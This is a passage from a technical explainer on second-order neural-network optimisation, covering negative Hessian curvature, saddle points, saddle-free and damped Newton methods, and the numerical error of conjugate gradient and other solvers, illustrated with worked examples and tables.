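Large negative eigenvalues mostly disappear early in training, as the measurements of ResNet-32 showed, but smaller ones remain much longer. Sagun and colleagues found negative eigenvalues in small networks trained well past the point where the loss stopped improving. These eigenvalues were orders of magnitude smaller than the largest positive ones. Widening the network did not change the proportion of negative eigenvalues.

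On harder data, the negative eigenvalues are larger relative to the positive ones. For ResNet-18 at the end of training on ImageNet, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the negative eigenvalues had a total size of 0.434 and the positive ones 0.449. With the eigenvalues squared, which gives more weight to large ones, the totals were 0.025 and 0.036. On CIFAR-10, the squared totals were 0.025 and 0.179. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that the earlier findings reflect small datasets, which a network can fit almost perfectly.

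This explanation fits the structure of H, since the residual term shrinks with the errors. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) predicts that the negative eigenvalues are on average proportional to the training loss, and its experiment found that their sum varies linearly with the loss. A language model never gets close to zero loss, because the next word is often unpredictable, so its residual term need not vanish.

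*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* reports that during language-model pretraining, the most negative eigenvalue is small compared with the largest positive one, but still makes the quadratic model diverge at every step size. Along an eigenvector with negative eigenvalue λ, gradient descent on that model with step size η multiplies the distance from the stationary point by 1 + η|λ| at every step. If the largest eigenvalue is at the stability threshold 2/η and the most negative one is 1 per cent as large in magnitude, the distance grows by 2 per cent per step, or a thousandfold in about 350 steps. A smaller η only delays this growth. Real training remains stable, so the quadratic model must be wrong about these directions over longer distances.

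Adam's preconditioner P can make negative curvature much more prominent. In their 150-million-parameter language model, Meterez and colleagues found that the negative eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian, P⁻¹H, were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at batch size 64 and significantly larger at 1,024. P can greatly change the size of the negative eigenvalues, but not their number, because it is positive definite. For example, a curvature of −0.001 along one parameter becomes −100 if Adam's estimate of the typical gradient for that parameter is 0.00001.

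Meterez and colleagues hypothesize that such tiny estimates come from rarely active neurons, though they have not tested this directly. The hypothesis would explain the extreme sizes, but not why the negative eigenvalues should be larger than the positive ones.

### How far the quadratic model holds

In *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019) trained a convolutional network with 3.3 million parameters on MNIST. At several points in training, they computed the Hessian's most positive and most negative eigenvalues and searched along each corresponding eigenvector for the step that most reduced the true loss.

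The quadratic model worked well along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, where the best multiple of the gradient component was close to 1/λ, as Newton's method assumes. Along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, the model was reasonable for small steps but failed quickly for larger ones. The best multiple there was not close to 1/|λ| and seemed unrelated to the eigenvalue. The loss also curved upwards more over long distances than expected from H, especially in these directions, which helps explain why real training does not diverge as the quadratic model does.

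Directions of negative curvature were also less stable over time. The curvature along the most negative eigenvector from step 2,500 was positive at many other steps, while the top positive eigenvectors changed far less. An optimiser that estimates H over many steps can therefore track large positive curvature much more easily than negative curvature.

Still, a typical negative direction offered a larger reduction in loss than a typical positive one, and the available reduction did not shrink as training went on. The positive directions offered more in total because there were far more of them. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022) likewise reports that moving along negative directions can reduce the loss substantially even after training. Alain and colleagues tested only one architecture and optimiser. Their method also left out the eigenvalues closest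 to zero, which made up more than 99.99 per cent of the total, so their results concern strong negative curvature and give little information about the rest of the spectrum.

### Saddle points and the saddle-free step

Dauphin and colleagues argue that saddles, rather than poor local minima, are the main obstacle to optimization in high dimensions. A stationary point is a minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If each eigenvalue of the Hessian were positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others, a stationary point in 20 dimensions would be a minimum about one time in a million. A Hessian's eigenvalues are not independent, but results from statistical physics on random functions support the same conclusion. In those functions, stationary points with a high loss almost always have many negative eigenvalues, and minima almost always have a loss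 close to the lowest possible.

Dauphin and colleagues tested this on neural networks by using Newton's method to find stationary points, since it is attracted to every kind. They ran it from many starting points on small networks trained on shrunken MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and recorded the loss and the fraction of negative Hessian eigenvalues where it stopped. The fraction tended to be higher where the loss was higher, as the theory predicts.

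Their remedy is to divide by the absolute values of the eigenvalues. The step is

d = −|H|⁻¹g,

where |H| has the same eigenvectors as H and the eigenvalues |λᵢ|. Dauphin and colleagues derive it by trusting the linear model of the loss only where it differs little from the quadratic model. The difference between the two is ½|dᵀHd|, which is never more than ½dᵀ|H|d. Minimising the linear model while holding this upper bound fixed gives the saddle-free step, up to its length.

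Near a saddle, the saddle-free step removes the distance from the saddle along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and doubles it along those with negative eigenvalues. The gain over gradient descent is largest where negative curvature is weak. With an eigenvalue of −0.001 and a step size of 0.5, gradient descent takes about 1,400 steps to double the distance, while the saddle-free method takes one.

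In their experiments, stochastic gradient descent, damped Newton and saddle-free Newton performed similarly on the smallest networks, but saddle-free Newton did far better as the networks grew. When they trained an autoencoder with seven hidden layers on MNIST, stochastic gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Switching to saddle-free Newton reduced the error to 0.57, compared with the best earlier result of 0.69. On a small recurrent language model, the switch again reduced the error after training had stalled, while a damped Newton method without the absolute values gave little improvement.

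The method worked on the tested problems, but these results don't establish that saddles caused the stalls. A long, nearly flat valley could also stall gradient descent, and dividing by small positive eigenvalues would help there too. The failure of the damped Newton method on the recurrent network is some evidence that negative curvature mattered.

### Gradient-flat points

Newton's method can also stop where the gradient is not zero. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) call a point gradient-flat if the gradient g lies in the null space of H, so that Hg = 0. This includes every stationary point, but also points where g is not zero. At those points the loss slopes along the gradient without curving, so the quadratic model has no minimum in that direction. The pseudoinverse of H maps g to zero, so a Newton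 step computed with it is also zero.

Minimising ½‖g‖² instead does not avoid the problem, because the gradient of that function is Hg. Frye and colleagues illustrate this with a function that depends on x as x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x. Its only minimum is at x = −3. At x ≈ 1.41 the curvature is zero and the slope is about 3.3, lower than at any nearby point. A method that works by reducing the slope can settle there instead of reaching the minimum.

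The two-parameter example has a gradient-flat point at a = b ≈ 0.577, where the gradient points along (1, 1) and the eigenvalue in that direction is zero. This one does not attract Newton's method. The pseudoinverse step is zero at the point itself, but the steps from nearby points are huge.

Frye and colleagues searched for stationary points of a small autoencoder trained on 10,000 MNIST images, shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. They used a Newton method designed for singular and indefinite Hessians, which had worked well on a linear network. Of 100 runs, 14 ended at likely stationary points, 28 ended in gradient-flat regions, and 58 ended at neither. In 99 runs, at least half of the gradient lay in the Hessian's approximate null space at some step.

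This casts doubt on the evidence that Dauphin and colleagues gave for the theory of saddles. When Frye and colleagues plotted the loss against the fraction of negative eigenvalues at gradient-flat points, they saw much the same pattern as Dauphin and colleagues had, although most of those points were not stationary. The few points that were probably stationary did not follow the pattern. Dauphin and colleagues had not reported how small the gradient had to be for a point to count as stationary, so their points may also have been gradient-flat. The theory could still be right, and the improvements in training loss do not depend on it.

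The networks in this experiment were far smaller than practical ones. Frye and colleagues expect larger networks to have more gradient-flat regions because their Hessians are more singular, but they did not test this. Replacing the Hessian's eigenvalues with their absolute values would not solve the problem, since zero eigenvalues would remain zero.

### What each remedy discards

The remedies for negative curvature give very different steps from a = b = 0.1, which lies between the saddle at 0 and the minimum at 1.

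| Method | Value of a and b after one step | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's method | −0.002 | nothing |
| Newton's method without the negative directions | 0.1 | all movement along negative curvature |
| G in place of H | 5.05 | the residual term |
| Absolute eigenvalues | 0.20 | the sign of the curvature |
| Cubic regularisation, with M = 6 | 0.41 | most of the difference between small eigenvalues |
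| Newton direction with the best step size, −8.8 | 1 | separate treatment of each direction |

The Gauss-Newton matrix G, used in place of the Hessian H, has no negative eigenvalues, so the quadratic model cannot fall without limit in any direction. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) gives this as the reason for using G and cites earlier studies in which G led to better optimisation than H. Near a saddle, though, the residual term that G omits can make up most of H. At a = b = 0.1, the eigenvalue along (1, 1) is −0.97 for H but only 0.02 for G. The Gauss-Newton step goes in the right direction but is far too long, and the loss rises from 0.49 to about 300. An optimiser would need damping or a step-size check to prevent this. Gauss-Newton methods can also get stuck at saddles, according to experiments cited in *Inexact Newton Methods for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization*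 (O'Leary-Roseberry, Alger and Ghattas, 2019).

The saddle-free step scales the gradient along each eigenvector by 1/|λ|, so it goes downhill in every direction. But its length along negative eigenvectors is a guess, because a downward parabola has no minimum, and measurements by Alain and colleagues suggest that 1/|λ| is a poor guess. The method also needs eigenvectors, because Hessian-vector products give Hv but not |H|v. For the large autoencoder, Dauphin and colleagues restricted each step to 500 directions. O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues instead compute the eigenvalues of largest absolute value and treat the others as zero, with damping so that the step follows the gradient in the remaining directions. On convolutional autoencoders, their inexact Newton methods often converged faster than first-order methods. But this approach gives up the curvature correction in the flat directions,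 where Newton's method could help most.

**Cubic regularisation.** This method adds a term that grows with the cube of the step length, and minimises

gᵀd + ½dᵀHd + (M/6)‖d‖³,

where M limits how fast H changes. The cubic term eventually outweighs any negative curvature, so a minimum always exists. The solution is a Newton step with M‖d‖/2 added to every eigenvalue, and this amount must be at least as large as the most negative eigenvalue. Any eigenvalue much smaller than that hardly affects the step. If the negative eigenvalues are larger than the positive ones, as in the preconditioned Hessian at batch size 1,024, the correction for positive curvature largely disappears. Alain and colleagues add that solving this problem takes an inner loop at each step, which may limit its use.

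Shea and Schmidt (2024), in *Don't Be So Positive*, keep the Newton direction but allow negative step sizes, so the optimiser can go backwards when the direction leads uphill. They prove convergence under very general conditions when a line search chooses the step size, and in their experiments this was often more effective than common ways of modifying H. It works perfectly in the two-parameter example because the gradient lies along a single eigenvector. When the gradient has components along several eigenvectors, the same step size applies to all of them. For the loss (x² − y²)/2 at x = 1, y = 2, the Newton direction leads uphill. Reversing it lowers the loss by increasing y, but also moves x away from its minimum at zero. At x = 2, y = 1, the Newton direction leads downhill, so the step size stays positive, and the best step ends exactly at the saddle.

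## How does numerical error grow when a system with the Hessian is solved?

When an optimiser solves a linear system with the Hessian, the solution contains errors because computers round numbers, iterative solvers stop early, and the gradient and Hessian usually come from a sample of the data. An ill-conditioned matrix can magnify these errors by up to its condition number κ. The actual magnification depends on the solver and the direction of the gradient. In ordinary training, sampling usually causes far more error than rounding.

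### The basic bound

Suppose the gradient g carries an error δg. The solution of Hd = −g then changes by −H⁻¹δg, whose length is at most ‖δg‖ divided by the smallest singular value of H. The length of g itself is at most ‖d‖ times the largest singular value. Combining the two gives

‖δd‖/‖d‖ ≤ κ · ‖δg‖/‖g‖.

The textbook chapter *Conditioning of linear systems* derives this bound and states a matching one for small errors in the matrix, with ‖δH‖/‖H‖ on the right-hand side.

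Rounding produces errors even when the data are exact. Each stored number and each operation can have a relative error of up to the unit roundoff u. A good direct solver returns the exact solution of a system whose matrix differs slightly from H. The relative difference is about u times a factor that grows with the size of the matrix. If we ignore that factor, the relative error in the step is at most about κu. The table uses the values of u for current GPUs listed in *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations* (Carson, 2026).

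| Format | u | κu for κ = 10³ | κu for κ = 10⁶ | κu for κ = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 4 × 10⁻³ | 4 | 4,000 | 4 million |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.06 | 60 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |

If the bound on the relative error is 1 or more, it guarantees no correct digits. At a condition number of κ = 10⁹, the bound therefore guarantees no correct digits in single precision and about seven in double precision.

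Bfloat16, a common training format, fails once κ exceeds about 250. For example, the matrix [1, 0.999; 0.999, 1] has eigenvalues 1.999 and 0.001, so κ is about 2,000. The bfloat16 number nearest to 0.999 is 1, so storing the matrix makes it singular before the solve starts. GPUs usually add up bfloat16 products in single precision, but this cannot restore digits lost when the inputs were stored.

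### Residuals and the direction of the gradient

A solver cannot measure its error without knowing the solution, so it usually monitors the residual, Hd + g. For the earlier loss (10⁶x² + y²)/2 at x = y = 1, the exact Newton step is (−1, −1). The step (−1, 0) has a relative error of 71 per cent, but its residual is (0, 1), which is about a millionth of the gradient's length. In the residual, the error in each direction is multiplied by the curvature there, so large errors in flat directions barely change it.

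The bound can also be far too pessimistic for a particular gradient. Banoczi, Chiu and colleagues, in *The Influence of the Right-Hand Side on the Accuracy of Linear System*, replace κ with a factor that depends on the right-hand side. For the Newton system it is

‖H⁻¹‖ ‖g‖/‖d‖,

which lies between 1 and κ. In the example it is about 707,000. But if the gradient pointed entirely along the flat direction, the factor would be 1. At x = 0.001 and y = 1, where both directions hold the same removable loss, it is 1,000, the square root of κ. Meterez and colleagues found the removable loss spread fairly evenly over the tail of a language model's spectrum, so the magnification of gradient errors there may be well below κ.

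A favourable gradient direction gives much less protection against rounding errors inside a direct solver. These errors act like a change δH in the Hessian and alter the step d by about H⁻¹δH d, which can be κu times the length of d whatever the direction of g. Banoczi and colleagues tested this in single precision on sixteen matrices with condition numbers between 10⁵ and 10⁷, using nine right-hand sides for each, including the most and least favourable directions. The error bounds were essentially the same for all nine right-hand sides, and the actual errors seemed to depend only weakly on which one was used.

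Banoczi and colleagues also found that, for a favourable right-hand side, the residual can be large even when the solution is good. In the example, if the gradient is (0, 1), the exact step is (0, −1). If rounding adds an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ to the first component of the step, the steep curvature turns it into a residual of 0.06, or 6 per cent of the gradient. An iterative solver with a tolerance of 1 per cent would continue, although its answer is already as accurate as single precision allows. They therefore recommend comparing the residual with ‖H‖‖d‖ instead of ‖g‖. This test avoids the unnecessary iterations, but it still cannot detect errors in flat directions.

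### Elimination and pivoting

The standard direct method is Gaussian elimination. It subtracts multiples of one equation from those below it until the last equation contains a single unknown, and then works back up. The number it divides by at each stage is called the pivot, and a small pivot can ruin the result even when the matrix is well conditioned. Take the equations

0.0001x + y = 1 and x + y = 2,

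whose solution is close to x = y = 1, and round every result to three significant digits. Subtracting 10,000 times the first equation from the second gives −9,999y = −9,998. Both numbers round to −10,000, so y = 1, and the first equation then gives x = 0. Exchanging the two equations before eliminating avoids the problem. The pivot is then 1, and the result is x = y = 1. This exchange of rows is called pivoting.

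The condition number here is only about 2.6, so the error comes entirely from the algorithm. The matrix is symmetric and has one negative eigenvalue, as a Hessian can. Symmetric positive definite matrices do not need pivoting, which is another numerical reason to use G with damping instead of H.

Elimination factors the matrix into two triangular matrices, L and U. In *Numerical Stability of Algorithms*, Higham bounds the rounding error by a quantity proportional to the product of the absolute values of their entries. In the example, both factors contain entries of about 10,000 without pivoting, but no entry exceeds 1 with pivoting. The bound also grows with the number of unknowns, n. For n of about 10⁷, Higham puts nu, the product of n and the unit roundoff u, at about 1.25 in single precision, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Such bounds assume the worst case for every rounding error.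 Carson notes that probabilistic analysis can replace n with its square root.

### An exact solver that follows the layers

A dense Hessian with millions of rows is too large for elimination. Rahimi instead applies elimination to a larger but sparse system with the same solution.

The earlier two-parameter network shows how this works. Its first layer computes z₁ = a, its second computes z₂ = bz₁, and its loss is (z₂ − 1)²/2. Write e for the error z₂ − 1, and let the parameters change by small amounts da and db. To first order:

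- The activations change by y₁ = da and y₂ = by₁ + a·db.
- The derivatives of the loss with respect to the activations change by s₂ = y₂ and s₁ = bs₂ + e·db.
- The gradient changes by s₁ in its first component and by ey₁ + as₂ in its second.

The last pair is the product of H with (da, db). Adding the damping term and setting the result equal to −g gives two equations, and the definitions of y₁, y₂, s₁ and s₂ give four more. The solver has replaced two equations with six, a step called lifting. Lifting helps in deep networks, where H couples every layer to every other, because each lifted equation involves only one layer and its neighbours.

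Rahimi then groups the unknowns by layer. This makes the matrix block-tridiagonal, with non-zero blocks only on the diagonal and next to it. Block elimination removes the layers one at a time in a single pass through the network, and a second pass in the opposite direction recovers the solution. If n is the larger of the numbers of parameters and activations in a layer, the computation for L layers grows as Ln³ and the memory as Ln². When the parameters outnumber the activations, elimination on the full Hessian would require computation that grows as L³n³ and memory that grows as L²n².

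For 1,000 layers with 100 parameters each, this reduces the number of operations from about 10¹⁵ to 10⁹, ignoring constant factors. Ordinary networks are much wider. A single layer that connects 1,000 neurons to another 1,000 has a million parameters, so it needs about 10¹⁸ operations and 8 terabytes of memory in double precision. The operations would take about four hours on an H100 GPU, at the 67 trillion double-precision operations per second that Carson lists for it.

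The derivation also covers only the loss on a single input. The Hessian of a batch is the average of the Hessians of its examples, but averaging their inverses does not give its inverse. To solve the system for a whole batch, the lifted equations would have to include the activations of every example, which would raise n once those activations outnumber the layer's parameters.

Rahimi warns that the block factorisation may be unstable. It inverts a block for each layer, and some of these blocks may be nearly singular even when the damped Hessian is not, just as the pivot of 0.0001 was tiny in a well-conditioned matrix. Rahimi suggests using a standard solver for banded matrices instead. Lifting does not change the solution, so an error in the gradient grows as much as it would without lifting.

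The paper contains no experiments, so the method's accuracy in practice is unknown. Rahimi announced a follow-up article on using the solver as a preconditioner to train deep, narrow networks. The article does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, and the description of Rahimi's code still describes this use as a hope.

### How fast conjugate gradient converges

For large networks, the usual choice is a Krylov solver such as conjugate gradient (CG). CG starts from d = 0 and keeps a residual r = −g − Hd and a search direction p. Each step moves d along p by the multiple

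rᵀr/(pᵀHp),

which minimises the quadratic model along that line. CG then updates the residual and combines it with the old direction to form a new one. In exact arithmetic, all the residuals are perpendicular to one another, and k steps minimise the model over every combination of g, Hg, …, Hᵏ⁻¹g.

Carson, Liesen and Strakoš (2022), in *Towards understanding CG and GMRES through examples*, give the standard bound for positive definite H. If ε is the error in d, then after k steps √(εᵀHε) has shrunk to at most

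2 · [(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)]ᵏ

times its initial value. For κ = 10⁶, a millionfold reduction takes about 7,000 steps, compared with about 7 million for gradient descent. For κ = 10⁹ it takes about 230,000.

The quantity ½εᵀHε is how much further the loss could fall under the quadratic model. Reducing this quantity by a factor of a million takes only about 3,800 steps at κ = 10⁶, because it depends on the square of the error. But when √(εᵀHε) has fallen by a factor of a million, the bound guarantees only a thousandfold reduction in the error's length ‖ε‖, since the remaining error may lie in the flattest direction. That is often enough for optimisation, but it may not be for an application that needs the solution itself.

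Carson and colleagues stress that the convergence of CG depends on the whole spectrum, so a large κ does not imply slow convergence. In exact arithmetic, CG takes at most as many steps as there are distinct eigenvalues, so it takes two if the only eigenvalues are 10⁶ and 1. A few outliers above a narrow bulk therefore add few steps. The long power-law tail of a language model's Hessian is much less favourable, because it has no tight clusters.

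### What rounding does to CG and Lanczos

CG is closely related to the Lanczos method, which builds the orthogonal vectors used to estimate spectra. Both save memory by computing each new vector from only the last one or two. Because H is symmetric, each new vector should be orthogonal to all the earlier ones, but rounding errors gradually make the vectors less orthogonal. Meurant and Strakoš (2006), in *The Lanczos and conjugate gradient algorithms in finite precision arithmetic*, trace the explanation to Chris Paige's 1971 thesis, which linked the loss of orthogonality to the convergence of the eigenvalue estimates.

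Once Lanczos has found the largest eigenvalue, later vectors should have no component along its eigenvector. Rounding leaves a tiny component there, and later steps amplify it until the method finds the same eigenvalue again. The computed spectrum then contains several copies of that eigenvalue, and finding the others takes longer. *Impact of metric characteristics of the matrix graph on the convergence* (2026) adds that the rounding errors in different CG vectors are correlated, so the vectors lose orthogonality much earlier than they would if the errors were independent.

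With rounding errors, CG usually still converges, but it takes more steps. Anne Greenbaum showed in 1989 that CG with rounding behaves almost like exact CG on a larger matrix with eigenvalues all very close to the original ones. The larger matrix has nearly the same condition number, so the bound in √κ remains a reasonable guide. But each original eigenvalue has become a tight cluster, so CG can no longer handle it in a single step. Meurant and Strakoš relate the delay to the number of independent directions the computed vectors span. If 1,000 steps produce only 800 independent directions, for example, CG has made about as much progress as it would in 800 steps without rounding.

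Rounding also limits the final accuracy, however long CG runs. CG updates its residual by a formula instead of recomputing −g − Hd from the current solution, and the updated residual slowly diverges from the true one. It can keep shrinking after the true residual has stopped. *On the Convergence Rate of Variants of the Conjugate Gradient Algorithm* (2019) compares three versions of CG that are equivalent in exact arithmetic and notes that they can reach different final accuracies. According to Meurant and Strakoš, CG can lose attainable accuracy very early, and later steps cannot restore it. They add that this limit on accuracy can matter for highly ill-conditioned systems and for solvers used inside an optimiser, which is how second-order training uses CG. Their survey assumes a positive definite matrix that is not close to singular, so it applies to a neural network's Hessian only after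 substantial damping.

Meterez and colleagues saw a loss of accuracy near step 100 on their 168-million-parameter language model at every precision they tried. The loss may come so early because the outlying eigenvalues of a network's Hessian converge within a few dozen steps, so copies of them start to appear soon afterwards. It is less clear why double precision did not postpone the loss, but errors in the Hessian-vector products may have affected all the runs equally.

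The remedy was full reorthogonalisation, which corrects each new vector against all the earlier ones to keep them orthogonal. Storing the vectors in 16 bits reduced the accuracy, but 32 bits were as accurate as 64. Losing orthogonality was therefore much more harmful than using single precision.

### Indefinite matrices and MINRES

Conjugate gradient (CG) divides by pᵀHp at each step, where p is the search direction. This quantity is positive for every non-zero p only if H is positive definite. At the saddle of (ab − 1)²/2, which is at a = b = 0, H has eigenvalues 1 and −1. If the right-hand side has equal components along the two eigenvectors, pᵀHp is zero at the first step and CG breaks down, even though the condition number of H is 1.

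CG also loses accuracy when pᵀHp is nearly zero. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and −0.99 and the right-hand side is (1, 1) in eigenvector coordinates. Then pᵀHp is 0.01, and the first CG step moves to (200, 200), although the solution is about (1, −1.01). In exact arithmetic, the second step would correct this. With rounding, the first step leaves an error proportional to the length of the intermediate vector, which is about 200 times that of the solution, so about two digits of accuracy are lost.

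MINRES searches the same set of vectors as CG but picks the one with the smallest residual, and such a vector always exists. In the example with eigenvalues 1 and −1, MINRES makes no progress at the first step and reaches the solution at the second.

MINRES can be much slower on indefinite matrices than CG is on definite ones. If the spectrum is symmetric about zero, only even powers of H help, so MINRES in effect works with H², whose condition number is κ². The worst-case number of steps therefore grows with κ instead of √κ. Each power of H² also takes two products with H, so for κ = 10⁶ the worst case is about 14.5 million steps instead of 7,000.

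Even an accurate solution may be useless, because the exact Newton step can lead towards a saddle. O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues therefore stop the solver when it meets a direction p for which pᵀHp is negative, a quantity CG already computes. They trained small convolutional autoencoders on MNIST from 50 starting points. The mean test error was 0.059 with CG (standard deviation 0.012) and 0.064 with MINRES (standard deviation 0.016), so MINRES had no clear advantage.

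### Neumann series

A simpler solver uses the matrix version of the geometric series 1/(1 − q) = 1 + q + q² + …, known as the Neumann series. Substituting I − ηH for q gives

H⁻¹ = η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …].

To apply the first terms to a vector b, start from x₀ = 0 and repeat

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + η(b − Hxₖ).

A Neumann series solves the system with one Hessian-vector product per step, and some methods for estimating influence functions use it. The iteration is gradient descent on a quadratic with step size η, so each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. The series converges only if ηλ lies between 0 and 2 for every eigenvalue.

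A single negative eigenvalue λ can make the recursion diverge. If ηλ = −0.001, each step multiplies the error in that direction by 1.001, and 10,000 steps multiply it by about 22,000. When η is one over the largest eigenvalue, this corresponds to a negative eigenvalue 0.1 per cent as large in magnitude as the largest positive one. Rounding does not cause this growth, so higher precision would not prevent it. Along a null direction, the recursion adds the same amount at every step, so if b has a component there, the estimate grows in proportion to the number of steps.

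If every eigenvalue is positive, the recursion is stable but slow. With κ = 10⁶ and the same η, 99 per cent of the error in the flattest direction remains after 10,000 steps. Rounding adds little further error, because each step also shrinks the rounding errors from earlier steps. The accumulated rounding error levels off at about κu relative to the solution, which is roughly the limit for a good direct solver.

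### Sampling noise is usually larger than rounding error

A mini-batch gradient is rarely accurate to anything like single precision. An error of 10⁻⁴ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 10⁻⁵ moves the Newton step by 10. Rounding a gradient of length 1 to single precision would move it by at most 0.006 in that direction. (For bfloat16, the corresponding limit is 400, so rounding can matter there too.)

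Adding data reduces this error slowly, because sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. Reducing the displacement from 10 to 0.01 would take a million times as many examples.

O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues include the effect in a convergence bound. Near a stationary point, the expected distance after one step of their inexact Newton-CG method contains a term that does not shrink as the method approaches that point. For a full step it is

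v/[(γ − εH)√N],

where v measures the spread of the gradients of individual examples, N is the batch size, γ is the damping, and εH limits the size of the most negative eigenvalue. With v = 1 and N = 10,000, the term is 0.1 if the gap γ − εH is 0.1, and 10 if the gap is 0.001.

Sampling also makes H uncertain. One result shows that, for a million parameters, about 3 million examples are enough to estimate H with 99 per cent confidence that the error is at most 1 per cent of the upper limit on the largest eigenvalue. Fewer may be enough, but even a 1 per cent error can reverse the sign of any eigenvalue less than a hundredth of the largest.

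*Small Steps and Giant Leaps* (Henriques, 2019) argues that sampling makes any Hessian estimate noisy and ill-conditioned, and that conjugate gradient (CG) is not robust to this. It proposes using gradient descent for the linear system as well, alternating those steps with the parameter updates.

Estimating H more accurately does not always improve training. O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues found that Newton-CG often performed worse on MNIST with larger Hessian batches. They suggest that a larger batch raises the rank of H and may worsen its conditioning. On CIFAR-10, the batch size made little difference per Newton step. The two networks had only 517 and 12,315 parameters.

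Carson generally advises choosing a precision whose rounding error is small compared with the other errors. If the gradient has an error of 1 per cent, single precision is more than enough to represent it, and double precision would mostly represent the noise more precisely. The solver's internal steps may still need higher precision, because rounding can cause a loss of orthogonality. Rounding also matters more when the gradient and Hessian are computed on the full dataset, because the training loss then has no sampling noise.

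### Numerical cures

Reorthogonalisation restores the properties that Lanczos and CG lose, but it requires a lot of memory. For the 168-million-parameter model, 7,000 CG steps would require storing about 4.7 terabytes of vectors in single precision. Many applications can run CG for longer instead. Meurant and Strakoš describe a similar alternative for eigenvalues, which is to let the copies appear and use convergence tests to identify the good estimates.

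**Iterative refinement** improves an inaccurate solution from a direct solver. It computes the solution's residual, preferably in higher precision, solves the same system with that residual on the right-hand side, and adds the correction to the solution. If each solve has a relative error of 6 per cent, the table's bound for κ = 10⁶ in single precision, six rounds reduce the error to about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

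Carson traces the method to work by James Wilkinson and his colleagues in 1948. Wilkinson later proved that it reaches an error of about u if 3nuκ < 1, with κ measured in a slightly different norm. For 1,000 unknowns in single precision, κ must be below about 5,600. This is a worst-case guarantee, and refinement often works for larger κ. A newer version computes each correction with GMRES, a Krylov solver for general matrices, and uses the factors from elimination as a preconditioner. The condition then depends on the κ of the preconditioned matrix, which can be far smaller.

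Iterative refinement suits methods that factor a small or structured matrix. It could also be combined with Rahimi's solver, since computing the residual of a damped Hessian system takes only one Hessian-vector product. But refinement solves the system as given, so any sampling error in the gradient carries over to the solution.

Higher precision is the most direct way to reduce rounding error, since each extra decimal digit makes κu ten times smaller. But it is slow on current hardware: according to Carson's figures, bfloat16 is about 30 times as fast as double precision on the H100. This favours methods that do most of the work in low precision and use higher precision only for a few sensitive operations. Computing matrix roots in low precision involves the same trade-off between speed and accuracy.

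Some loss of accuracy is avoidable by reformulating the problem. For squared error, G is proportional to JᵀJ, whose condition number is the square of that of J. Forming the product can therefore destroy information that J still contains. Take

J = [1, 1; 0.0001, 0; 0, 0.0001],

which has a condition number of about 14,000. In single precision, κu is then about 0.0008, so solving with J directly can give about three correct digits. The diagonal entries of JᵀJ are 1.00000001 and the others are 1. Single precision rounds all four to 1, which makes the matrix singular.

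The Gauss-Newton step is also the d that minimises ‖Jd + r‖, where r holds the differences between the outputs and their targets. A solver can find d without forming JᵀJ by using a QR factorisation, which writes J as a matrix with perpendicular columns times a triangular one. This helps most when the linearised network can fit the targets almost exactly. If a large misfit remains, the solution's sensitivity to small changes in J grows with κ(J)², whichever algorithm is used.

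## How do damping and early stopping make Newton steps usable?

The Newton step tends to be longest along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. Gradient noise and the quadratic model's inaccuracy away from the current parameters are also worst along these eigenvectors. More accurate arithmetic fixes neither problem, but damping and stopping the solver early help by shortening the step there. Each acts as a filter that keeps a fraction of the Newton step along each eigenvector, and the fraction is smallest where the curvature is smallest.

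### Damping as a filter

Damping by an amount γ replaces the system Hd = −g with (H + γI)d = −g. The eigenvectors stay the same and every eigenvalue rises by γ. Along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue λᵢ, the result is the Newton step multiplied by

λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ).

The table compares damped Newton, with γ = 0.01, and gradient descent on a quadratic loss whose Hessian has eigenvalues 100, 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. Gradient descent uses a step size of 0.01, which is one over the largest eigenvalue.

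| Eigenvalue | Fraction of the Newton step kept | Steps to halve the distance, damped Newton | Steps to halve the distance, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 6,900 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 70 | 690,000 |

The method keeps Newton's speed in directions with eigenvalues well above γ. In directions with eigenvalues well below γ, it turns into gradient descent with step size 1/γ. That step size is 100 here, 10,000 times that of plain gradient descent, because the steep directions no longer limit it.

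Damping also lowers the condition number, in this case from a million to about 9,900. This reduces the standard bound on the number of conjugate gradient (CG) steps needed to cut the error by a factor of a million from about 7,000 to about 720. If H has no negative eigenvalues, the damped condition number can't exceed 1 + λmax/γ, even if H is singular. Damping also makes the Newton step less sensitive to gradient noise. In the earlier example, a gradient error of 10⁻⁴ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 10⁻⁵ moved the step by 10, but with γ = 0.01 it moves the step by only 0.01.

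Stronger damping also greatly reduces rounding error. In *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning*, Wang, Barthélemy and Taylor (2026) computed damped Gauss-Newton steps for two small digit classifiers in single precision and compared them with double-precision results. With a damping factor of 10⁻³, the error of the standard method was between 21 and 280 per cent of the step. With a factor of 1,000, it was at most 0.00044 per cent.

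### Too little damping can be worse than none

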